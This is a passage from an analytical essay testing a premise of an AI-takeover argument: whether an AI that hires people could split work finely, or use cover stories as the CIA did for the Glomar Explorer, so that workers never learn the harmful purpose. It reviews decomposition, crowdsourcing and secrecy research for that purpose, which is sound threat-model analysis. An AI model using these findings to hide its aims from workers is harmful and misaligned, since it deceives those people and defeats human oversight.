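Ought's staff wrote the claims themselves and picked ones that suited short arguments, which should have made the task easier than judging claims in general. But the judges disagreed widely about the same steps, which suggests that the instructions were unclear and that better training might have helped a lot. With 49 arguments about reviews by one critic, it is hard to tell which mattered more. The experiments with people show that dividing a short piece of reasoning can take far more time than it saves, but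 they leave open whether harder reasoning can be divided, since nobody gave a practised team enough time to find out.

### Models take over from people

Language models soon made this kind of research much cheaper. In 2021 Jeff Wu and colleagues at OpenAI, including Christiano, trained a version of GPT-3 to summarise whole novels. The model summarised short passages, then groups of summaries, until one summary was left. People could check each step without reading the book. A few of the results were as good as summaries written by people, but many read like lists of events. The model also received summaries of earlier parts of the book, so the pieces were not quite context-free.

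In 2023 Ansh Radhakrishnan and colleagues at Anthropic had a model split questions into subquestions and answer each in a separate context, where it could not see the original question or the other answers. The final answers were somewhat less accurate than when the model reasoned through the whole question at once. But its written reasoning was a more faithful account of how it reached them, which was much of what Christiano had wanted from small steps.

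Some newer models split problems this way as part of their ordinary reasoning. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) describes models that open a fresh context for a subproblem, work on it there, and copy only the answer back.

### A million steps with the strategy supplied

In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. Solving it with 20 disks takes at least 1,048,575 moves, and language models working alone had usually made a mistake within the first few hundred. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) gave each move to a separate call to GPT-4.1 mini, a small, cheap model, and the system made every move correctly.

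Each call received the position of the disks, the previous move and a strategy for solving the puzzle. It returned the next move and the new position. The system discarded any reply that was too long or in the wrong format, because such replies were often a sign that the model's reasoning had gone wrong. It repeated the call until one answer was three votes ahead of every other.

The voting matters because a million steps leave almost no room for error. Suppose the model gets each move right with probability *p*, and all its wrong replies agree with one another, which is the worst case. If the system asks until one answer is *k* votes ahead, the chance that the right answer wins is

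*p*<sup>*k*</sup> / (*p*<sup>*k*</sup> + (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>).

At *p* = 0.999, a system without voting has about a 37% chance of getting through the first thousand moves without a mistake, and practically no chance of finishing that way. With *k* = 3, the wrong answer wins the vote about once in a billion moves, so the system finishes without a mistake about 99.9% of the time. At *p* = 0.99, that chance falls to roughly a third, but raising *k* to 4 increases it to 99%.

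This calculation assumes that errors are independent. If the model gets a particular position wrong every time, more votes won't help. Meyerson and colleagues tested this assumption by running 10,000 sample moves twice, and no move went wrong both times. In the full run, one move still took 18 rounds of voting.

All the moves follow from a strategy that people worked out long ago, and a short computer program can carry it out without a language model. Meyerson and colleagues distinguish *insight*, or coming up with a plan, from *execution*, or following it, and say they tested only execution. Their system is therefore a very reliable version of the clerks who each do one step of a known procedure. In a preliminary trial, they also let models choose how to split a problem, with promising results, but the problem was multiplying large numbers, which schoolchildren learn a procedure for.

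They also think that extreme decomposition would make AI safer, because an agent that sees one tiny step has little opportunity to do harm, and agents that work separately would find it harder to collude. But by the same reasoning, if an AI employed people and showed each of them one tiny step, they would find it harder to notice a harmful plan or organise against it.

### Procedures from earlier successes

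*Subagents vs Agent Skills* (Piriyakulkij, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) tested decomposition on a more varied set of long tasks from many fields. An *agent* is a model that works through a task step by step, using tools such as a web browser or a code editor. A *subagent* is a second agent that the main agent starts for part of the job. It has its own context, sees only what the main agent sends it, and returns only its result.

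The tasks came with human-written instructions for some of their parts. Subagents that followed these instructions did no better, and sometimes worse, than a single agent that read the instructions and did everything itself. The instructions contained useful knowledge but rarely specified what inputs a subagent would need or what it should return.

Piriyakulkij and colleagues then produced new instructions that specified the procedure, inputs and outputs for each part. With these, the subagents did better than the single agent, especially when the underlying model was small.

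The team wrote the new instructions, however, by running a capable model three times on every task and extracting procedures from the successful attempts. They could do this for 64 of the 87 tasks, and they left the other 23 out of the comparison. An employer could use the same method to divide work that someone has done before, perhaps on a harmless project. It would be much less useful for designing something that nobody has built, because there would be no successful attempt to learn from.

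*Decompose, Don't Expand* (2026) tested nine models, ranging from one small enough to run on a laptop to one of the most capable available. When the tasks were split into simple pieces and ordinary code handled whatever had a fixed answer, all nine models scored the same. The stronger models still did better on the one task that could not be divided. If this holds more widely, an employer who divides work well can use less able workers for the pieces, but still needs able ones for whatever cannot be divided.

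### Parallel and sequential tasks

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), a paper by Google researchers and their collaborators, compares single agents and teams more broadly. They tested nine models on six kinds of task, with each model working alone and in four types of team. In one type, a coordinator handed out the work and checked the results. In another, the agents worked in isolation and the system combined their output at the end. The other two let agents talk to each other, one with a coordinator and one without. Teams and single agents had the same total computing budget.

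The teams did best at financial analysis. Single agents scored 34.9% on average, and teams with a coordinator scored 63.1%. One agent could read a company's official filings while another followed the news and a third considered the effects on the company's operations. None had to wait for the others, and the coordinator combined their findings. Even the isolated agents did much better than a single agent, though they may have benefited as much from making several attempts as from dividing the work.

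Teams did worst at crafting objects in the video game Minecraft, where each step changes what the player can do next. Single agents scored 56.8%, the best type of team scored 34.6%, and isolated agents scored 17.0%. In one example, a single agent looked up the recipe for a stone wall, put the stone in place and made the wall. A team assigned one agent to find the recipe and another to check the supplies, which everyone could already see. Only the third agent did anything necessary, and the messages between the agents used up computation they needed for reasoning.

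The average effect of using a team, across all the tasks and types of team, was almost exactly zero. Kim and colleagues also estimated that mistakes multiplied about four times as much among isolated agents as in teams with a coordinator that could catch them.

The Tower of Hanoi is as sequential as a task can be, yet a million separate calls completed it, which counts against their conclusion that sequential tasks are bad for teams. The important difference may be in what one worker has to tell the next. In the Tower of Hanoi, the next worker needs only the positions of the 20 disks, not the moves that led to them. Similarly, in Simon's building, a room's average temperature was enough to predict its effect on the next room. The Minecraft team was also badly organised, so its failure shows that dividing a short job by role can be wasteful, not that the job could not be divided well.

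The models in this study date from 2025. Stronger agents might coordinate better, but they might also need less help. Kim and colleagues found that using a team tended to worsen results once a single agent could do more than about 45% of a set of tasks. On real software problems, where single agents solved 52.2%, every type of team did worse, some slightly and some considerably. But they tested only 20 software problems with each combination of model and team type, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

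### Research reports and software

In *When to Use Subagents*, Yuan, Wu and colleagues (2026) offer a way to tell which tasks will suit a team. They draw a task as a network, with a dot for each step and an arrow wherever a later step depends on an earlier one. A *bridge* is an arrow that alone connects two parts of the network. If you cut the task at a bridge, only one result has to pass between the two parts. Bridges are a simpler idea than treewidth, but both concern how much the people on either side of a boundary need to know about each other's work.

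They compared a single agent, three existing methods for organising teams, and their own method, which starts a subagent only where it predicts a bridge. With the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the scores out of 100 were:

| Task | Single agent | Three existing methods | Splitting at predicted bridges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work at a computer's command line | 76.7 | 67.5 to 71.5 | 75.5 |
| Writing a whole software project | 48.7 | 41.0 to 47.4 | 49.2 |
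| Research reports | 51.5 | 48.4 to 54.4 | 55.2 |
| Everyday tasks | 53.6 | 52.7 to 65.9 | 71.8 |

A second model, GPT-5.6 Luna, produced a similar pattern. The software tasks had few bridges, and the existing methods always did worse on them than a single agent. The research and everyday tasks had more bridges. But research reports improved by only about four points, and they test how well an agent finds and organises what people already know. An agent can look up the history of a technology separately from its cost, but forming a new hypothesis that explains both may be harder to divide this way.

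Subagents in this system could normally look up another agent's results when they discovered that they needed them. When Yuan and colleagues turned this off, the score on everyday tasks fell from 71.8 to 66.2 with four agents and from 64.0 to 53.5 with six. The score on research reports fell by only about two points. So even where the tasks divided well, subagents benefited from information that nobody had thought to give them at the start.

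The second test fixed the division of labour before work began. This made almost no difference to research reports but lowered scores by about three points on everyday tasks, which vary more. Von Hippel's engineers have a similar reason to compare designs for a computer before deciding how to divide the project.

### What a handover costs

These results seem to conflict with a mathematical argument against teams in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (Anchan and Sen, 2026). A summary cannot contain more information about a task than the material it summarises, so a single agent that makes perfect use of everything it has seen should do at least as well as a team with the same computing budget whose members pass summaries to each other.

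Models use their context imperfectly and tend to make more mistakes as it gets longer. A team of agents avoids some of these mistakes by starting each agent with a fresh context, but it loses some information at each handover. Whether to divide a task depends on whether the long context or the handovers would do more harm.

Anchan and Sen illustrate this with an agent that checks a list of transactions one by one. In their example, which uses made-up but plausible numbers, a fresh agent gets about 1% of transactions wrong. An agent that carries on alone gets the 22nd wrong 5% of the time and the 100th wrong 19% of the time. Each handover ruins the work 2% of the time. Multiplying the chances of success at each step gives the following comparison with a team whose members do five transactions each:

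| Transactions | One agent gets all of them right | Team gets all of them right |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 84% | 85% |
| 20 | 57% | 71% |
| 100 | 0.002% | 16% |

If a handover ruined the work about 10% of the time instead, the team's chance of success at 20 transactions would fall to 56%, slightly below the single agent's. Whether dividing a task helps can therefore depend on how good the notes are, as the relay programmers found.

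They also tested the idea with a real model. They measured how fast a single agent deteriorated and how much a handover hurt performance, and predicted that a team would start to outperform the single agent at 10 transactions. The team did better at 20, 50 and 100, and its success rate was within nine percentage points of the prediction each time. They did not test fewer than 20, so they haven't confirmed where the advantage begins. They also used only one bookkeeping task, which is a narrow basis for a general rule.

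How someone divides the work can matter more than whether they do. Anchan and Sen cite a comparison by Jwalapuram and colleagues in which six automatic methods for organising teams mostly did worse than asking one model several times and taking the most common answer. On one task with a lot to read, the automatic methods failed, but a division of labour designed by an expert raised GPT-5's score from 57.0 to 96.5. The pieces worked because the expert acted as an integrator, choosing them with an understanding of the whole task.

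### Sorting the results

Much of the disagreement between these experiments disappears when they are sorted by three properties of the task.

| Task | Did someone know the steps beforehand? | Were the pieces independent? | Could anyone check a piece alone? | Result of dividing the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi (Meyerson and colleagues) | Yes | No, but a short message was enough | Yes, by voting | No errors in a million moves |
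| Tasks with written procedures (Piriyakulkij and colleagues) | Yes, from earlier successes | Mostly | Partly | Better than one agent |
| Financial analysis (Kim and colleagues) | Roughly | Mostly | Partly, by a coordinator | Much better than one agent |
| Research reports (Yuan and colleagues) | Roughly | Mostly | Partly | Usually slightly better |
| Software projects (Yuan and colleagues) | No | No | Partly, by running tests | Usually worse |
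| Project Euler relay | No | No | Sometimes | 4 of 40 solved |
| Film-review arguments (Ought) | Yes, by experts who had read the review | No | Rarely | 69% right at best |

The entries for independence and checking are rough judgments, and these experiments differ in so many other ways that the table cannot show which property matters most. The film review experiment suggests that knowing the steps is not enough. The experts knew the whole review and chose the steps, but the judges still made mistakes when the meaning of a quotation depended on text they couldn't see.

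Creative work would have "no" in the second column almost by definition, and integrative work would have "no" in the third. Most of the successes are elsewhere in the table, which gives some support to the premise that such work goes badly without the overall picture. But software is the only clear example here of a large integrative task, and dividing it often lost only a few points, which an employer with time to spare might accept.

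### Context was missing, but not purpose

All of these experiments restricted what workers could see of the surrounding work, but none tried to hide what the work was for. The film-review judges knew they were evaluating claims about a review, and every call in the Tower of Hanoi experiment included an explanation of the puzzle. The subagents that lost access to each other's results did worse because they lacked particular facts, which an employer could often supply without revealing the purpose. The experiments therefore provide evidence about context-free work, but little about people who have all the technical context and don't know what the work is for.

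Current models may also be much better at context-free work than the 2018 volunteers were. A 90-second limit does not put a model under stress, and a model can read a ten-page document in a moment. The tree that was unfinished after two months had 195 assignments, which a group of models could do in an afternoon. Someone could now repeat Ought's experiments with thousands of trees instead of 49, and the results might be quite different.

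People may not benefit from decomposition in the same way, though. Models benefit partly because a fresh context spares them the mistakes they make in a long one. A person who has worked on a project for a year usually understands it better than a newcomer, so dividing the year among fifty newcomers would lose much of that understanding. Voting also costs little when models do it. An AI that hired people and wanted a lead of three votes would have to pay at least three of them for every step and stop them from discussing their answers.

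Models would make it easy to test the effect of knowing the purpose. A researcher could give two teams of agents the same files for an engineering project and tell only one team what the product was for. The main difficulty would be choosing files that did not reveal the purpose, since a capable model might work it out from the specifications, as Doodson worked out from the tides that the location was Normandy.

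## Creative work divided among strangers

An employer on Mechanical Turk, the website where Chandler and Kapelner hired people to click on cells, can divide an article or a short story among dozens of people who never meet. Researchers have tried this several times, usually with more time and many more people than Ought had for its relays. Their experiments come closest to testing directly whether people can do creative work in pieces.

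### Articles in sections

In 2011 Aniket Kittur and colleagues used a system called CrowdForge to produce short encyclopedia articles about New York City. One worker wrote an outline, a list of headings such as "History" and "Geography". For each heading, several other workers submitted one fact apiece, with a link to its source. Another worker turned the facts for that heading into a paragraph, and the software joined the paragraphs without further editing. The contributors never spoke with each other, according to Carnegie Mellon University, where Kittur worked.

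The team made five articles this way. On average, each took 36 small jobs and cost $3.26. For comparison, they paid eight people $3.05 each to write a whole article alone. Fifteen new workers rated each article out of 5 on its facts, spelling and grammar, structure, and how much they liked it. The group articles averaged 4.01 and the individual ones 3.75. Simple English Wikipedia's article on the city scored 3.95. The group articles also varied less in quality, although one had a bad outline that spoiled the later work.

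With only thirteen articles, the difference between the two averages was barely distinguishable from chance. The comparison also favoured the group, because someone paid $3 for a whole article has good reason to stop early, and the individual articles were only about 60% as long as the group's. An article like this is also hardly integrative, since the paragraph on getting around the city can be good even if the one on its history is poor.

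Kittur's team then tried the harder task of turning a scientific paper into a news story. The paper showed that songs become hits partly because people hear that others like them. Two professional journalists helped plan the work, which took 31 kinds of subtask and cost about $100. Workers struggled when they had to read the whole paper and pick out its most important point for the story's opening. They did better when they saw only the paper's abstract and an example opening written from a different abstract.

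Four raters, including a journalist and the paper's first author, gave 16 of these openings average scores from 1.25 to 6.25 out of 7. None of the openings mentioned another important finding, that it was very hard to predict which songs would become popular, though the paper's author said many professional reporters had missed this too. The workers managed with less context because the paper's authors, who understood all of it, had already written a good summary.

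### Stories with a shared goal

Fiction is more integrative, because a new ending may require a different beginning. For Kim, Sterman and colleagues (2016), in *Mechanical Novel*, this made it a good test of whether a crowd could coordinate without a leader. They gave Mechanical Turk workers an idea, one to three sentences long, for a story with six scenes. Five people each wrote a version of the first scene, others voted for the best one, and the crowd moved on to the next scene. The first draft then went through five rounds of revision:

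1. Five workers read the whole story. Each wrote down something they liked, something they wished were different, and a suggestion beginning "What if".
2. Other workers voted on the suggestions, and the winner became the goal for that round. One example was to have a boy learn a lesson about the importance of family.
3. Ten workers chose which scenes would have to change to achieve the goal, and suggested how. The system opened a scene for editing if at least four of them chose it.
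4. Others voted for the best suggestion for each open scene. Several writers, who saw both the goal and the suggestion, rewrote the scene, and voters picked the best version.

The comparison group started from the same five drafts and also did five rounds. Its workers voted on which scenes to edit and edited them, but never agreed on a goal. They presumably had to read the story to choose the scenes, so the groups differed mainly in whether they had a shared goal, not in how much of the story they could see.

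Kim and colleagues then asked 215 new workers to compare two finished stories developed from the same draft. Not everyone answered every question.

| Question | Votes for the story with shared goals | Votes for the story without |
|---|---|---|
| Which has better imagery? | 162 | 52 |
| Which has a more complete plot? | 145 | 67 |
| Which has a better writing style? | 143 | 72 |
| Which is more original? | 136 | 75 |
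| Which did you like better overall? | 133 | 82 |
| Which is more coherent? | 115 | 98 |
| Which has fewer spelling and grammar mistakes? | 82 | 130 |

The shared goals clearly helped with plot, but the difference in coherence could easily be due to chance. In one story, a girl called Kaley has a toy elephant that disappears. In the version with shared goals, her mother dies when Kaley is a baby, but later suggests leaving out peanuts to catch the elephant. Kaley wakes up to find the elephant in her bed, and in the next paragraph she is still out looking for it. Everyone who worked on the story could have read all of it, so hidden context does not explain these mistakes. They more likely happened because nobody was responsible for the whole story.

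The stories with shared goals were also about 60% longer, which may account for some of their advantage in imagery. The comparison included only five pairs of stories, and having 215 readers does not make up for that. The method was also expensive. An average story took about 428 tasks by 225 people and, at 85 cents a task, cost more than $360.

In a separate test, a professional writer put a different flaw into each of six copies of a finished story. When the flaw was an abrupt ending, 61% of the votes from workers with a shared goal went to the right scene, compared with 30% from workers without one. When it was a set of typing errors, the figures were 9% and 50%. Workers with a goal for the whole story seem to have paid less attention to small mistakes as a result. When the flaw was unnecessary characters, most of these workers' votes went to the right scenes, but none of their four edits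 solved the problem.

The kind of goal also mattered. In an early version of the system, workers agreed on an outline but stuck to it so closely that they hardly developed the story. When they agreed on a theme or moral instead, they had trouble turning it into specific changes. "What if" suggestions worked better because they described something that should happen in the story. So telling people what a piece of work is meant to achieve may not help much unless they can also see what to change.

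These workers needed a goal for the story, but they did not need to know why anyone wanted the story. The same suggestions would have improved it whether it was for a magazine or an experiment. A writer would need to know more about the purpose if, for example, the story was meant to comfort a particular child whose mother had died.

### Changing the plan

In these experiments, the crowd could change its goals but not the steps it followed. Fixed steps can be efficient with skilled workers. *Expert Crowdsourcing with Flash Teams* describes groups of experts hired online who passed work along a planned sequence of tasks. They designed prototypes, developed courses and made animated films in half the work time of self-managed teams. But when some of the same researchers tried this approach on more open-ended projects, the teams kept failing because nobody could plan all the tasks in advance.

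*No Workflow Can Ever Be Enough* (2017), by Daniela Retelny, Michael Bernstein and Melissa Valentine, examines how fixed workflows limited strangers hired to do web development. According to notes on the study in 1Cademy's *Workflows Prevent Workers from Pivoting* (2021), each step in a fixed workflow is something one person can complete alone, which encourages people to think about their own step and not the final product. Even when workers saw a better option, the workflow prevented them from taking it. People at an early step could also make a design decision that was incompatible with a later one, which was more likely because they communicated little with each other.

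Teams organised by role, whose members could talk to each other and change the plan, adapted better. But they sometimes worked in a poor order or missed essential steps that a workflow would have included. Some fell apart when they did not plan early, according to 1Cademy's *Workflows Minimize Coordination Challenges*.

An earlier system called Turkomatic asked crowd workers to divide up a job as well as do it. 1Cademy's *Crowdsourcing Workflows* reports that this succeeded when the employer edited the plan and gave feedback, but that without the employer, workers had to plan with only a limited understanding of what the employer wanted. This is closer to evidence about purpose than most of these studies provide, although not knowing the employer's preferences about the product is not quite the same as not knowing its final use.

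In *Flash Organizations*, Valentine, Retelny and colleagues tried to combine an initial structure with the freedom to revise it. They gave three people from outside the research team a budget and six weeks to make a complex product with workers hired online. A medical student wanted an app that would let ambulance crews send patient details to a hospital before arriving. A team of game makers wanted a storytelling card game, and an employee of the consulting firm Accenture wanted a website for planning workshops with clients.

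The software arranged workers into roles and teams, and showed everyone the timeline. Each new worker got an introduction of less than five minutes to the organisation's purpose and the tasks before and after their own. Anyone could copy the current plan, change their copy and send it to the person above them for approval. In all, 93 workers did 639 tasks and made 566 changes to the plans.

Some of these changes would have been hard to foresee. The ambulance app's developers told the student that they could not continue without someone to build its data storage, so he hired three more developers. User tests later showed that the app did not suit the most serious injuries. The student sketched a new design, and the team leaders turned it into 15 more tasks. In a strict workflow, the original developers could have finished every task correctly and still produced an app that did not suit the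 most seriously injured patients.

All three projects finished on time, and expert reviewers judged each product to be of at least average quality. But there was no comparison group, so the results show only that strangers can do this kind of work when they know its purpose and can change the plan, not that either condition was necessary. Together, the projects also cost $89,445, which paid for a lot of skilled labour.

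Ordinary workers made 31% of the changes in the card game project but none in the ambulance project, where team leaders made 93%. Ordinary workers on the ambulance project could still raise problems in conversation, but they did not have to revise the plan themselves. A secretive employer might therefore need to give the full technical picture only to a few team leaders. This is close to Compton's 1942 proposal for more "responsible persons" free of compartmentalization.

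### One editor for the whole

The card game needed a short poem on every card. Its makers hired twelve poets, then realised they wanted a consistent tone and hired another poet to review the poems and turn them into a set. This division of labour suits poems on separate cards because each has to fit the words on its own card, and an editor can adjust one poem's tone later without rewriting the others. It would be much harder to have twelve people each write one scene of a play and a thirteenth make the plot coherent.

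Nobody compared the edited poems with the originals, but Kittur's team made a similar comparison in a small experiment. Twenty workers each wrote an outline for an article about the oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. Twenty others each received three of these outlines and combined the best parts, without adding anything new. When judges compared a combined outline with an original, they chose the combined one 61% of the time. Judges chose seven of the originals in 35% or fewer of their comparisons, but they chose every combined outline more often than that. So someone who sees several people's work together can improve it without speaking to them.

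An editor can also set the direction beforehand. Kim, Cheng and Bernstein's *Ensemble* put one leader in charge of each story's vision and let a crowd contribute within limits the leader set. In a month-long competition, more than a hundred volunteers started over fifty stories this way. Stories had tended to sprawl when there was too little structure, while too much had stifled people's creativity.

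However, ideas may be lost if only the editor can see everyone's work. *Enhancing Creativity as Innovation via Asynchronous Crowdwork* (Murukannaiah, Ajmeri and Singh, 2022) found that online teams inventing products were more creative when their members reflected on each other's ideas. An editor can pass ideas between people who never meet, but it is hard to know beforehand who will find each one useful, as it was with Taylor's work on unstable surfaces at Los Alamos.

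### Small contributions in full view

Like the crowd experiments, the Polymath projects in mathematics combined many small contributions, but their contributors could see everything. In early 2009 the Cambridge mathematician Timothy Gowers invited readers of his blog to help find a new proof of the density Hales–Jewett theorem, which concerns a version of noughts and crosses on a board with many dimensions. According to the theorem, filling any fixed fraction of the squares, however small, always completes a line once the board has enough dimensions.

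Gowers asked people to post short comments with one idea each, even if it was half-formed, rather than develop it at length on their own. Over 37 days, 27 people posted about 800 mathematical comments, and Gowers announced that they had probably found a proof. The proof was correct and later appeared in a leading journal.

People can therefore do difficult creative work through small contributions, at least when everyone can see everything. But the volunteers included two Fields medalists, Gowers and Terence Tao, and no comparison group tried to prove the same theorem without access to each other's comments. Even with full access, not everyone understood everything. The comments came to about 170,000 words, and newcomers found it hard to catch up, so participants wrote summaries and set up a wiki. Ought's relay players had a similar problem and far less time to catch up.

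A later project was easier to divide. In 2013 Yitang Zhang proved that there are infinitely many pairs of prime numbers no more than 70 million apart. Polymath volunteers reduced this distance to 4,680. Zhang's argument had three stages, and each passed only one or two numbers to the next, so people could improve one stage without working on the others. Everyone could see the whole project, but many of the improvements did not depend on seeing it.

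James Maynard, working independently, made the next large advance with a different method, which reduced the distance to 600. He and the Polymath volunteers then used it to reach 246. Dividing the existing argument into stages was a good way to improve each stage, but Maynard had to rethink how the argument worked.

### Language models as planners

If one editor can supply the coherence that separate workers cannot, a language model might be able to do the same without telling any of them about the whole work. *Human-AI Writing as Distributed Cognition* (2025), a review of research on collaborative writing, finds that such writing tends to lose coherence, particularly when it is creative. It predicts, but does not show experimentally, that well-designed AI tools could help preserve coherence much better than human teammates do.

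*Human Tool* (2026) tested an arrangement in which an AI agent divided up a task, tracked progress and called on people for judgments. On a creative task, a language model scored the results 68.4 on average, compared with 58.6 for a comparison group. Human judges preferred them 61% of the time. Interviews suggested that people did better because they could spend their time on important decisions while the agent handled the coordination. The experiment compared ways of coordinating, and it is good evidence that AI can take over that work, but it did not compare people who knew the goal with people who didn't.

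A model that coordinates people also has to identify when it needs their help. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), a model divided each question into about nine subtasks on average. It answered those it was confident in and flagged the other 20% for people. On factual questions that required several steps, people received nearly half of the subtasks. On another set of questions they received only 0.5%, and the improvement there came from dividing the questions rather than from human help. None of this was creative work, but the method has an obvious weakness for stories and designs, because a model won't flag a contradiction it hasn't detected.

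Managing a whole project is harder than dividing a question. In the 20 simulated workflows of *Orchestrating Human-AI Teams* (2025), AI managers based on GPT-5 struggled to reach the goal, obey the constraints and finish quickly at the same time, though models have improved a lot since then. In real workplaces, *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) finds no measured difference in performance when AI takes on managerial roles, but workers dislike having an AI manager.

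None of these studies shows that a model can replace the shared view for strangers who each see only one piece of a creative project. It probably could for a short story, since a current model would very likely detect that Kaley's elephant was already in her bed. But it could also write the story for much less than $360, so it would not need the strangers. Projects are harder when they depend on people's knowledge that the model lacks, such as how an app will work in a moving ambulance. The model would then have to find out which parts of that knowledge mattered before it could decide how much to tell them.

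AI agents that hire people today often seem to request simpler tasks than creative work. YeckehZaare (2026), in *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, examined 981 job advertisements, all but one from RentAHuman. Of the advertisements from accounts labelled as agents or bots, 75% required action in the physical world, proof of location or repeated monitoring, compared with 55% from accounts labelled as human. The sample was not random, and the labels may not show who wrote each advertisement. Still, jobs like these often need little context, and *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) points out that context-free tasks are easier to compartmentalize and give to less trusted workers.

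## False purposes, guesses and refusals

To design something well, people have to know its *technical objective*, which is what the finished thing must do. They may still learn little from this about its *ultimate use*, which is who will use it and for what. The fourth premise of the takeover argument, that giving people the overall picture discloses the purpose, holds only where they can infer the ultimate use from the technical objective.

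Suppose a company asks an engineer for a drone that can carry a five-kilogram box forty kilometres at night and lower it on a cable. The engineer needs to know how windy it will be and how hard the box may hit the ground. But the box could hold blood for a rural hospital or drugs for a prison. If the company says it is blood, the engineer will design much the same drone as for drugs, because hospitals and smugglers have similar needs. The claim becomes harder to believe if the company also wants the drone to fly without lights and keep no record of its route.

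A cover story can therefore work for creative projects too, if an innocent customer might order nearly the same object. In the 1970s the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) used one to build a very unusual ship in public view.

### A mining ship with a claw

In March 1968 the Soviet submarine K-129 sank in the North Pacific with nuclear missiles and code equipment aboard. The Soviet navy could not find it, but the Americans did, under more than 16,000 feet of water. The CIA's plan to raise it secretly was called Project Azorian. According to Robarge (2012), in *The Glomar Explorer in Film and Print*, the target weighed 2,000 tons, and the deepest ship salvage until then had been from 245 feet.

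The CIA gave the most open-ended part of the work, deciding how to do it, to people who knew the purpose. Aid, Burr and Blanton (2010) report in *Project Azorian* that a team of CIA engineers and specially cleared contractors did not settle on a method until October 1970. An enormous ship would lower a claw on three miles of steel pipe, grip the wreck and pull it up through a *moon pool*, an opening in the bottom of the hull.

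The cover story was that the billionaire Howard Hughes wanted to mine manganese nodules, lumps of ore on the deep seabed. His ship would lower a mining machine on a long pipe and raise it when it was full. Gizmodo's *That Time The CIA And Howard Hughes Tried To Steal A Soviet Submarine* quotes a 1974 memo to Henry Kissinger, the Secretary of State, on why this story suited the project. Deep-sea mining was a new industry, and apparently no company had yet committed to developing the equipment, so outsiders had nothing to compare the ship with. Hughes was rich, secretive and known for odd ventures.

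The story fitted some parts of the system much better than others.

| Part | Would a mining ship need it? | How the CIA dealt with the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Derrick, pipe and thrusters | Yes | There was little to hide |
| Moon pool | Yes, but perhaps not such a big one | Nobody knew what size was normal |
| Claw | No | Lockheed assembled it inside a covered barge |
| Other secret equipment for the mission | No | It came aboard in 24 vans at Long Beach, California |

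*Submerged* (Milgrom, 2020) follows several engineers at Global Marine, the firm that designed the ship. Most of the people who designed and built it believed the mining story, and many never learned otherwise. The shipyard alone had 250 engineers and more than 3,000 production workers working on it.

Charles Canby, a young engineer, had instructions to add the outsized moon pool. He thought the specifications were odd but never questioned them. His friend Chuck Cannon kept track of the ship's weight and balance. After construction began, Cannon found that the ship would have almost no stability during its heaviest lift. He needed to know how much the load weighed to work this out, but not what it was.

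The remedy was harder to choose without knowing the secret. Making the ship ten feet wider meant redesigning nearly all of it and made it too wide for the Panama Canal. Someone had to weigh this against the risk of a broken pipe and the short season of calm weather at the site, so John Graham, the chief architect, took the problem to the CIA.

Steve Kemp, another of the ship's naval architects, is the best evidence here against the premise. The CIA never cleared him, and most of his colleagues thought this was because he was known to dislike President Nixon. He was too valuable to lose, so he stayed. When Graham became seriously ill, Kemp made inspections for him. During sea trials, Kemp and Canby worked out that the crew should open the gates under the moon pool only in calm water, and rewrote the manual to match. Canby knew the truth by then, and could have caught a mistake that followed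 from the false story. Still, Kemp did integrative work on a new kind of ship without knowing its ultimate use, and apparently did it well.

John Hollett caused more trouble. His job was to find customers for the mining technology, and he sensibly tried the US Navy. This brought him so close to the real purpose that his boss reprimanded him and the CIA had to tell him the secret. A cover story gives people a reason to take initiative, and some of what they do will serve only the false purpose.

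The claw's designers could hardly have worked from the mining story, because the claw had five grabbers on one side and three on the other to fit the way the wreck was lying, and a steel mesh to catch any missiles that slipped out. The crew also had to know the real purpose, because they would be handling a wrecked submarine. They found out at Long Beach in autumn 1973, after the ship's voyage from the east coast. Canby, who had joined as an ordinary seaman expecting to mine manganese, compared it to "hearing the facts of life for the first time". He soon became the mission's naval architect.

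In August 1974 the claw lifted the wreck partway before some of the claw's arms broke. Former CIA director William Colby, cited in Bennett's *The Glomar Explorer Program and Public Release* (2024), said that only about a third of the target reached the surface, without the missiles or the codes. Engineers blamed brittle steel and a seabed harder than they had expected. Neither fault was obviously due to secrecy, and the claw's designers were probably among the best informed people on the project.

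Thomas Blanton, one of the editors of *Project Azorian*, suspects that secrecy did harm earlier, when the CIA was deciding whether to build the ship. He finds the Navy's suggestion of examining the wreck with a small submersible more convincing, and he thinks the CIA "only talked to themselves". The CIA did consult some outsiders, including Lockheed's best-known aircraft designer. But if Blanton is right, secrecy deprived the project of good advice on that decision, even though the people who built the ship managed without knowing its real purpose.

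The project stayed secret for more than five years, until a burglary, rather than a shipbuilder's guess, led to its exposure. In June 1974 burglars broke into the Los Angeles office of one of Hughes's companies, and afterwards nobody could find a memo about the project. The CIA told the FBI, which told the Los Angeles police, who told a go-between for someone offering to sell back the stolen papers. By March 1975 the story was on front pages across the country, and the government cancelled a second attempt. According to Robarge, the memo apparently never left the building; a security guard had found it and later destroyed it.

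### Labels for drone software

An employer can also hide what the work is for without telling workers anything false. Project Maven was a US Defense Department programme to help analysts sort through drone video with AI, and Google worked on it from 2017. The software needed training images in which people had marked buildings, trees and other objects. Google sent satellite images to CrowdFlower, later called Figure Eight, which divided the marking among crowd workers.

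The Intercept (2019) reported that these workers did not know they were working for Google or the military. One former worker said people on the platform were usually told the reason for a task, such as that drawing boxes around a product would help machines recognise it. Such an explanation describes the technical objective accurately and fits many uses, including the labels the company supplied for driverless cars. The results improved as engineers wrote better guidelines.

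Google employees found out about the contract in 2018. IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* (2026) reports that about 4,000 of them signed a petition and several resigned. Google announced it would not renew the contract. In September 2018, an account executive at Figure Eight said he was unaware of any discontent among the crowd workers.

Knowledge may explain why the two groups acted differently, but they also differed in many other ways. The crowd workers could read the news too, though they may have had no way to tell whether their own images had been for Maven. They were contractors in countries as far apart as Venezuela and Indonesia, with few ways to question a client whose name they didn't know. Gizmodo pointed out that Google's employees were relatively wealthy and much better placed to push back. Most of the 4,000 can't have been working on Maven, so they posed a threat to Google's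 business as a whole.

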